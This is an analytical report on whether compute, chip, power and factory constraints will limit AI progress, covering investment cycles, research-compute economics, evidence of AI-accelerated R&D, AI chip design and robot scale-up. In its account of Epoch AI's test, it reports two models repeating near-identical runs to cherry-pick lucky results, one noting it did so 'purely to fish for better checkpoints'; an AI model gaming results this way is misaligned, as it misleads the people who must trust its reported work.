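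Recent prices support the slower depreciation rate, or an even slower one. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in a single quarter. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. But these prices reflect a shortage. A lender needs to know what the chips would sell for in a glut, and nobody has yet had to sell a gigawatt of used AI chips quickly.

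Investor confidence can change quickly. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite stock index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices then partly recovered. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1. Such swings needn't affect construction, because companies pay for it under contracts that run for years. A long slump would affect it by making it harder to sell shares, renew loans and find guarantors. Lenders have already become more careful. Brill says they increasingly want faster repayment and prefer finished data centers to ones still under construction.

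### Railways, fiber and used chips

Earlier investment booms left useful infrastructure behind even when investors lost their money. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the years after 1845, but the country's network more than doubled by 1850 because companies finished many of the lines they had started. The Federal Reserve compares the AI buildout with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Several of the biggest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. Much of the fiber lay unused for years, and internet companies later bought capacity cheaply.

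Railway track and fiber last for decades, while chips become outdated in a few years. A company that buys cheap AI chips three years after a crash gets much less for its money than one that bought old fiber. A smaller share of the AI buildout is long-lived. About 35% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to data centers, which last 7 to 40 years, and the rest went to servers and networking. Grid connections and permits, which are among the slowest things for a new developer to get, would also survive a crash.

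An outdated chip still does as many calculations as when it was new. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of renting AI compute, so rents could fall by more than 80% before many owners saved money by switching their chips off. If an owner went bankrupt, its lenders would sell the chips to someone who could charge less. A crash would therefore make it cheaper to run existing models, which would help a hospital or law firm that was slow to adopt AI. It would do less for developers who want a training system several times larger than any existing one, because somebody would still have to pay to build it.

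If a crash halved spending instead of keeping it flat, the world's compute would take three years to grow 2.6-fold, rather than the one year it took during the boom. That two-year delay in raw compute might be shorter if chips got cheaper once the shortage ended.

Whether steady investment would have done better than a boom and a crash depends on when we compare them. Suppose each path costs $1.2 trillion over six years, and the compute a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. One unit of compute is what $100 billion buys in the first year.

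| Year | Spending with boom and crash | Total compute | Steady spending | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | 1.0 | $100 billion | 1.0 |
| 2 | $300 billion | 4.9 | $140 billion | 2.8 |
| 3 | $500 billion | 13.4 | $180 billion | 5.9 |
| 4 | $100 billion | 15.5 | $220 billion | 10.7 |
| 5 | $100 billion | 18.4 | $260 billion | 18.1 |
| 6 | $100 billion | 22.1 | $300 billion | 29.3 |

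The boom gives developers more than twice as much compute by the third year as steady investment does. Steady investment has almost caught up by the fifth year and is a third ahead in the sixth, because it buys more of its chips after they have improved. Shortages during the boom would raise prices and let steady investment catch up sooner. But developers might use their early lead to build AI that earns enough to prevent the crash.

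A crash could do its most lasting damage to chipmaking capacity. If orders for AI chips collapsed, TSMC, the memory makers and ASML would have good reason to cancel their expansion plans and distrust the next forecast, much as the memory makers did after their losses in 2023. Used chips would be cheap for a while, but when demand recovered, the industry would again have to wait two or three years for new factories.

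## How far progress depends on larger training systems

If new chip factories opened two or three years late, AI developers would still have the chips they were already using. They could use a bigger share of those chips for training, or get more out of them with better software. How much shortages of chips, memory and electricity would slow AI depends on how well these measures could make up for them.

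### Who gets the chips

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so serving customers seems to take roughly 30% to 50% of a leading developer's compute.

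Commercial success makes it expensive to keep so many chips for research. Anthropic's quarterly growth figures imply revenue of about $16 billion in that half year, or more than $5 for every dollar of compute that served customers. Yet in March, when Anthropic was so short of capacity that it rationed its heaviest users, it still used most of its compute for research. The company presumably feared that a weak next model would drive away far more customers than rationing did.

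Over a longer period, customers pay for more research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. So strong customer demand can take chips away from training this month and still pay for many more training chips in two years.

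Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its research compute, as part of a proposal to make the pace of AI development more visible. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of that compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

A forecast from April 2025 expected much bigger shifts. It belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected how the leading company would use its compute:

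| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The experiments' share jumps because AI researchers would have more ideas than the company could test. The AI researchers' share stays at 6% because running more of them would only take chips away from the experiments.

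Dean called these shares a best guess. The 2026 share for customers is close to Anthropic's, but the share for experiments looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and training compute even in 2024, although Dean may define the categories differently. AI researchers may also be using more compute than Dean expected. If research takes two thirds of Anthropic's compute, 12% of research compute is 8% of the total, twice Dean's forecast for 2026.

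### A larger share for training

Arithmetic shows why Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for only another year or two if total compute grew more slowly. Suppose a company's total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its largest training run uses 15% of it. To grow fivefold a year, the run would need 34% of the total after one year, 77% after two and 176% after three. Even if the company gave it every chip in the third year, the run could grow only about 2.8-fold that year, and afterwards no faster than the total.

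Most companies would stop well before 77%. They would have to take the chips for extra training from serving customers, which pays for the next round of chips, or from experiments, which produce better algorithms. A company that cut its experiments might end up training a very large model with outdated methods.

Anthropic hasn't had to make this choice yet. Its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If each dollar also buys 30% more compute every year, its total compute grows 5.2-fold a year, and training compute can keep growing at the old pace without taking a larger share. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year, so training's share of its compute would have to rise by about 28% a year to keep that pace. Starting from 15%, the share could rise at that rate for more than seven years before reaching 100%. But both companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's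 stock of AI chips, which can continue for only a few more years.

### Can researchers replace compute?

AI research needs people (or AI systems) to think of ideas and write code, and it needs compute to test those ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

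Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 41% more compute per researcher and spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher and spends a larger share of its budget on it.

For the investment loop, we want to know what happens when research labor becomes abundant and compute doesn't. A standard formula is

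Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labor. All three equal 1 today. With K fixed at 1, the formula gives these speeds:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
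| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No limit |

Adding researchers can speed up progress only to a certain maximum when σ is below 1, but without limit when σ is 1 or more. Small differences in σ hardly matter for a company with 10 times the labor, but they matter a great deal for one with 1,000 times.

The most direct evidence on σ comes from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Researchers compared each company's compute per employee with the cost of renting chips relative to wages. As compute got cheaper, the companies used much more of it, which implies a σ of about 2.6, with a standard error of 0.7. If this estimate is right, labor can replace compute very easily.

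The answer reverses if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A single computing operation got cheaper over that decade, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became far more expensive. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they needed such experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.1, with a standard error of 0.3. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

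The researchers preferred the second version and concluded that compute could seriously limit a software-driven acceleration. However, their data only weakly support this conclusion. They had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which is one of the things they needed to measure.

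The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs for research. But they may buy chips because they expect more customers, or get them through a deal with an investor such as Amazon. They may also hold back on hiring because managers can't absorb new staff fast enough, even when another researcher would be worth more than another rack of chips.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

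Some researchers expect that once AI can do AI research, progress will keep accelerating even without new hardware, because better algorithms would produce better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. Davidson, whose takeoff model included a weaker form of this feedback, calls the result a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out his reply to the strongest objection, that the automated researchers would run out of compute for experiments.

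Epoch AI had made that objection using American manufacturing, where economists put σ at about 0.7. It argued that with a value like this, the acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI got that result, but calculated that progress would peak at no more than about six times its current speed, then slow down because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

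Davidson starts by doubting that we can learn much from factory data. Economists usually measure short-run effects, when the ratio of labor to equipment varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion might raise it by a factor of 100,000. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies change how they work to use more of whatever is plentiful. A factory may need years to reorganize, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. These arguments give good reason to distrust a σ of 0.7, but they also give reason to distrust any other single value, including Davidson's.

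Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. That would be a very large effect from talent alone, but it rests on eight guesses about something nobody has tried.

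He next argues that compute isn't really the scarce input. Researchers need experiments, and an algorithm that halves the compute for each experiment lets them run twice as many on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that the experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. An algorithm that doubles the efficiency of a test run does the same for the largest training run, so the frontier advances too, and the company can run no more near-frontier tests than before.

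Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has been falling for ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which rules out a simple version of the bottleneck. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a leading company's own compute grew along with its training runs, so it may have been able to run about as many near-frontier experiments as before. Small experiments could also miss the biggest algorithmic gains if those appear only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

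Davidson also finds the implied speed limits too low to believe. A limit of six means that a billion brilliant AI researchers, working on today's chips, couldn't improve algorithms even ten times as fast as people do. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small models and remove waste from every layer of the software. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. People who know the field can reasonably disagree about this, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic might defend a low limit.

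Finally, a compute bottleneck would stop AI researchers only if it blocked even the methods that don't use much compute. They might collect better training data, for example, or build better tools around an existing model, although the methods still available may not yield much progress.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that this differs from Epoch AI's view, and says that if σ is within his range, the bottleneck would have little effect in the early stages. In the table, 1,000 times the labor makes progress 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1, which suggests the bottleneck could matter sooner than he says.

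The formula also leaves out the chips needed to run AI researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use more than $7,000 of AI output a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that is more than $1.75 million each. AI research labor becomes abundant only if the company has spare chips, or if better software lets each AI researcher run on far fewer of them.

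### What happened in 2026

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models' time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

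A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, four times the 2.5-fold growth in the compute of new chips. The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

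Compute, as well as software, contributed to the difference. The leading developers' compute grew faster than the industry's, and they were also moving it into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the approaches that worked. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that growth sped up from about threefold to tenfold a year for this reason, and will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large part of the compute. METR's data showed no such slowdown by November. The faster progress may not extend to all kinds of work, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

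METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speedup, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

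METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be the most important finding for the investment loop, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks can also be hard to see in advance. For example, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the importance of practice tasks for reinforcement learning became clear only after they had proved useful.

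Compute may deserve more of the credit than METR gave it. Researchers who become more productive have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speedup to less than half. The calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

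software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute both double, the pace of progress doubles too, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. With compute fixed, labor would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so this is a plausible correction rather than a measurement.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the speedup as proof that compute isn't an extreme bottleneck, but thinks it could become one later. The arithmetic supports this view. If σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, even unlimited labor can barely double the pace. Doubling it would take 5.2 times the labor if σ is 0.71, 4.5 times if σ is 0.83 and 4 times if σ is 1. Nobody can measure research labor precisely enough to tell these apart, so a doubling is very weak evidence about which of these higher values is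 right.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could also invent new training techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to come up with one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for that. The technique also seemed to copy older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that lucky results would make their techniques look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." A person would have to check all of their work, which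 uses up some of the labor that automation is supposed to save.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched it. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

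These results fit METR's. AI can double a laboratory's speed by doing the engineering while people choose what to work on. For now, a lack of good ideas and judgment seems to limit fully automated research more than a lack of compute does. If models improve at both ideas and judgment, compute will probably become the tighter limit, because people will no longer be slowing the work.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

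In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects the growth of training compute to drop sharply after about 2028 if AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by then. Nesov compares the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, with a factor of 1.4 coming from better value for money and the rest from bigger budgets.

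At that pace, the leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov found barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen without a commercial breakthrough. Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold improvement continues. Training systems would have become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

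Nesov saw little else that could replace larger training systems as a source of progress. Many developers use designs in which only a small part of the model works on each token, and these need especially large amounts of text. A 2028 model of this kind would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens, but developers might have only 100 trillion, and repeating them 14 times would give poor results. Nesov also suspected that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In one set of experiments, the original models overtook the versions trained further with reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts at each problem, somewhere between 8 and 400.

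Events since then have weakened parts of this argument. A $140 billion system now looks affordable, since nine cloud companies may spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Time horizons have also grown rapidly, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning has so little to add, at least in software. The 2030 figure is still daunting, since one system would cost about as much as the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend on everything in 2026.

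The slowdown might also be milder than Nesov expected. A commenter on the article argued that chip factories would keep expanding and that chip designers would have to accept lower profits, so compute might grow about 1.56-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22.

Nesov's figures cover only hardware. Suppose better software has been multiplying effective compute threefold a year, roughly its recent pace. The effect of a compute slowdown then depends on what happens to software:

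| Training compute | Software | Effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55× a year | 3× a year | 10.7× a year | 2.9 years |
| 1.4× a year | 1.7× a year (half speed) | 2.4× a year | 7.8 years |
| 1.4× a year | 3× a year (same speed) | 4.2× a year | 4.8 years |
| 1.4× a year | 9× a year (double speed) | 12.6× a year | 2.7 years |
| 1.4× a year | 729× a year (six times the speed) | About 1,000× a year | 1 year |

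If finding better algorithms requires ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips slows both hardware and software, as in the second row. Physical bottlenecks would then largely determine how fast AI improves, and a rush to build would speed up progress only as far as factories and power plants could keep up. If software keeps improving at the same speed, the shortage still adds about two years to the time needed for a thousandfold gain.

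If AI assistance doubles the speed of software progress, it makes up for the whole slowdown in compute. Anthropic may already have achieved such a doubling, but any such doubling happened while its compute was growing rapidly, so we can't assume it would last through a shortage.

The last row is close to the speed limit that Davidson derived from Epoch AI's σ for manufacturing. Even a bottleneck that tight would allow extremely fast progress for a while, if AI researchers were capable and numerous enough to reach the limit. Epoch AI's objection is therefore mainly about how long an acceleration could last. A year of such fast progress would matter a great deal to an electricity company or a town council deciding about a data center.

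Chips would still limit how much work AI could do, but a software-driven acceleration would loosen that limit too. If better software cut the compute needed for each job to a tenth, the same chips could do ten times the work, although demand might grow even faster.

A shortage would also take time to slow the models' progress. Developers need a while to learn how to use a much larger system well, and a company that stops expanding can find better uses for the chips and people it already has. Another commenter on Nesov's article guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. The same commenter thought, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. These guesses are hard to test because the leading developers'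 compute has never stopped growing. If they are about right, a shortage that lasted only as long as it takes to build a chip factory would be nearly over before most of the slowdown appeared.

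## Whether AI can speed up its own supply chain

AI might end a chip shortage sooner by helping to make more chips. In the strongest version of the investment loop, AI takes over the work that limits its own growth. It first designs better chips that existing factories can make, then plans new factories and prepares their permit applications, and finally directs robots that build factories, power stations and more robots.

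Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's reply on compute bottlenecks, distinguishes three feedback loops. The software loop is Davidson's software intelligence explosion, which needs no new hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI also improves chip design and manufacturing. In the full industrial loop, AI and robots also build more factories and expand their supplies of power and materials. A company can install new software in hours, but a new chip takes a year or more to reach data centers, and a new factory takes several years to build.

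### Better chips from existing factories

An advanced chip usually costs more than $400 million to develop and takes hundreds of people 18–36 months, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers describe the circuits in code, check that they behave correctly, and work out where everything goes on the silicon. They then send the final layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

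AI already helps design production chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that Google used its AlphaChip system in three generations of TPUs. Customers of the design software company Synopsys have completed more than 100 tape-outs with its AI optimization tool. Synopsys reports that productivity more than tripled and power use fell by up to 25%, but it sells the tool, and the 25% is a best case. In a more modest example, the chip design researcher Igor Markov said that turning written descriptions of a chip's power wiring into formal ones now takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, although someone still has to check the result.

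Demonstrations have gone much further. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent, built by the startup Verkor, that took a simple processor from a 219-word description to a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. A few months later, a new version of the agent spent 80 hours designing a much larger chip to help run language models. Verkor tested the design in simulation and laid it out for a reprogrammable chip, which is much cheaper than manufacturing it. Verkor had too few servers to simulate more than 64 tokens of text at a time. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

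OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a better test because the company plans to use it in huge numbers. OpenAI (2026) says its own models helped it take the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for such an advanced chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026) count about 16 months from hiring the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which is still very fast. But they expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. If AI had halved the 16 months, the chips would have arrived eight months sooner in a process of about three and a half years.

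We also can't tell how much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI, because OpenAI spent heavily and hired an excellent team. The company credits AI with shrinking one type of circuit by 8% and another by 10%. Even if the whole chip had shrunk by 10%, a factory would get only about 11% more chips from each wafer. AI may have helped more once the chips came back from the factory. OpenAI's coding agent wrote much of the low-level software, and the chip's output at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks.

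Checking the circuits is a bigger job than writing them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) estimates that checking takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of chip development. In a hypothetical example from Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), writing the code takes 20% of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, but the whole project goes only about 1.2 times as fast. AI can help with the checking too, but an agent that misunderstands the requirements may write a faulty circuit and then a test that the circuit passes.

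Checking chip designs better could save more time than producing them faster, because a mistake can mean having to manufacture the chip again. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of projects produced a working chip on the first attempt and 75% ran late.

Even when factories are full, the chip-technology loop could make up for the whole slowdown in compute growth if AI doubled the pace of chip design. In the earlier estimate for 2030, with AI using every EUV machine, new compute grows about 75% a year, and better designs alone would give 40% growth a year. If designers made two years' progress every year, that 40% would become 96%, and new compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, which is the current rate.

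That would be hard to achieve. The 40% was a guess, and some of the past improvement came from better manufacturing and more memory. New designs would also have to reach production twice as often, and, as with Jalapeño, much of the wait comes after the design is finished. Chips are also getting harder to design. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says their complexity grows about 50% a year while designers' productivity improves 20%. A team of fixed size would need to become another 25% more productive every year to keep its schedule from getting longer.

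### Planning and starting up a factory

AI could shorten factory planning by drawing up layouts, finding clashes between pipes and cables before anyone installs them, and writing permit applications. In 2025, for example, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a system that drafts the engineering and safety reports for nuclear permits. But officials still have to review each application, the public may have a legal right to comment, and opponents can go to court.

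Other delays are physical. The factory has to wait for EUV machines and transformers, and concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its full design strength. After the machines arrive, technicians have to install and test them, then raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If a test batch takes eight weeks to pass through the factory and engineers need six rounds of adjustments, the rounds take 48 weeks, even with AI analyzing each result instantly. AI could save 24 weeks by choosing adjustments well enough to need only three rounds, but each round would still take eight weeks.

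If a factory project takes four years and AI halves the time needed for steps that make up 60% of it, those steps shrink from 2.4 years to 1.2. The other steps still take 1.6 years, so the whole project takes 2.8 years.

| Speed of the steps AI helps with | Time for those steps | Time for the other steps | Whole project | Other steps' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 4.0 years | 40% |
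| 2× | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.8 years | 57% |
| 4× | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 73% |
| 10× | 0.24 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 87% |
| Instant | 0 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 100% |

Doubling the speed of the steps that AI can speed up saves 14 months, and doubling it again saves seven. After that, making those steps instant would save only another seven. As they get faster, the steps that AI can't speed up account for a growing share of the project's length, and eventually almost all of it.

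Even so, cutting the delay from four years to 2.8 helps a lot. In the earlier equation for delayed investment, with companies ordering one new unit a year for each unit they have, it raises growth from 35% a year to 44%. Cutting the delay to 1.6 years raises growth to 60%.

In the table, each step starts only when the previous one ends, but in a real project many steps overlap. AI might therefore finish the plans a year early and save no time, because the electrical transformers would still arrive on the same day. It could also save more time than the table shows by finding steps that builders can safely do at the same time.

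### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of this calculation. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, production depends on many tasks, each of them essential:

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. They assume that σ is below 1, so if machines do an unlimited amount of every task but one, total output equals the output of that one task, the weak link. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ(1/Yᵢ). If 1/Yᵢ is the time task i takes, this is the factory calculation, in which the times add up.

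Jones and Tonetti used the model to estimate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. For the AI supply chain, this suggests that making AI even faster at chip design will eventually matter less than getting it to do something new, such as installing lithography machines.

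In the economists' simulations of the future, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The economists warn that the numbers in their draft may change. The numbers also depend on a list of automated tasks that they got by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

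Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously people take weak links.

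These forecasts are for the whole economy, and the AI supply chain could move faster. Fixing a bottleneck in it is very profitable, so companies will put their money and their best AI into doing so. They don't need to automate hospitals or schools to make more chips. But this supply chain also includes some of the hardest manufacturing work to automate, such as making near-perfect mirrors for EUV machines, and investment has expanded that work only slowly so far.

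### Robots that build factories

Robots would help most where builders are scarce. They could work through the night, and a company could move them to a remote site without housing thousands of workers. Construction would still have to wait for concrete to harden and for ships to bring heavy equipment.

Current robots do far less than this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Car and electronics factories are major buyers. Production of these arms doubles only about every eight years, while output of humanoid robots was about 16,000 and doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because humanoids can't do much useful work yet.

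Most construction robots do one repetitive job. In 2024, the power company AES introduced a robot that lifts solar panels into place, and said it could cut installation time and cost by as much as half. Even if AES is right, the claim covers only one step, and a solar farm also needs foundations, wiring and a grid connection.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They compare this with the Second World War, when growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. New robot factories would take 6–9 months to build in China if cost didn't matter, but two years or more in most Western countries.

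Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful, but precision gears for the joints are not. The world makes enough of these gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry uses any. Gear makers could expand more easily than chipmakers because they don't need cleanrooms.

At the low end, one year's output would be 1.5 million robots. If each worked as well as a person, they would provide almost four times the 400,000 workers needed to build 100 gigawatts of data centers. Robots could therefore end the shortage of data center construction workers within a few years of becoming capable, long before they could run a chip factory's whole supply chain.

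### How fast could robots multiply?

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which are the heart of Forethought's argument for an "industrial explosion". Forethought describes three phases:

- **AI directs human workers.** People keep doing the physical work, but AI tells them what to do and organizes production. Forethought's 2025 work on the subject argued that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
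- **Robots replace the workers.** With present technology, it estimated that a fully automated industrial base could build a copy of itself in about a year.
- **Machines build things atom by atom.** These machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases this partly on living things, which already do so.

The estimated doubling time of one year seems possible for robot assembly. Denain and Rivière calculate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000–120,000 factory staff. If humanoids could do all these jobs, the factories would need only three to six days to make enough to replace these workers. Labor would then be plentiful, and the doubling time would depend on how long it takes to make buildings, machine tools and parts. Chinese companies can already build a factory in less than a year. But the calculation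 leaves out workers at suppliers, mines and power stations.

In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement may be stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to think so is that a second identical factory makes as much as the first, while new algorithms get harder to find.

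They also discuss how doubling times could fall to a week as manufacturers get better with practice. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 20% less time, which is about how much solar panels fall in price with each doubling of total production. The first three doublings take 2.4 years, and the next ten take only 2.3. By then industry is about 8,000 times its original size, and the next doubling would take about 20 days. If practice didn't help, those 13 doublings would take 13 years.

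Compute would grow as fast as the number of robots only if chip factories did too. If robots double every year and chip factories every three years, after six years there would be 64 times as many robots but only four times as many chip factories. Some of the extra robots could help build chip factories, but only if they could also make the specialized machines inside.

### Limits and replies

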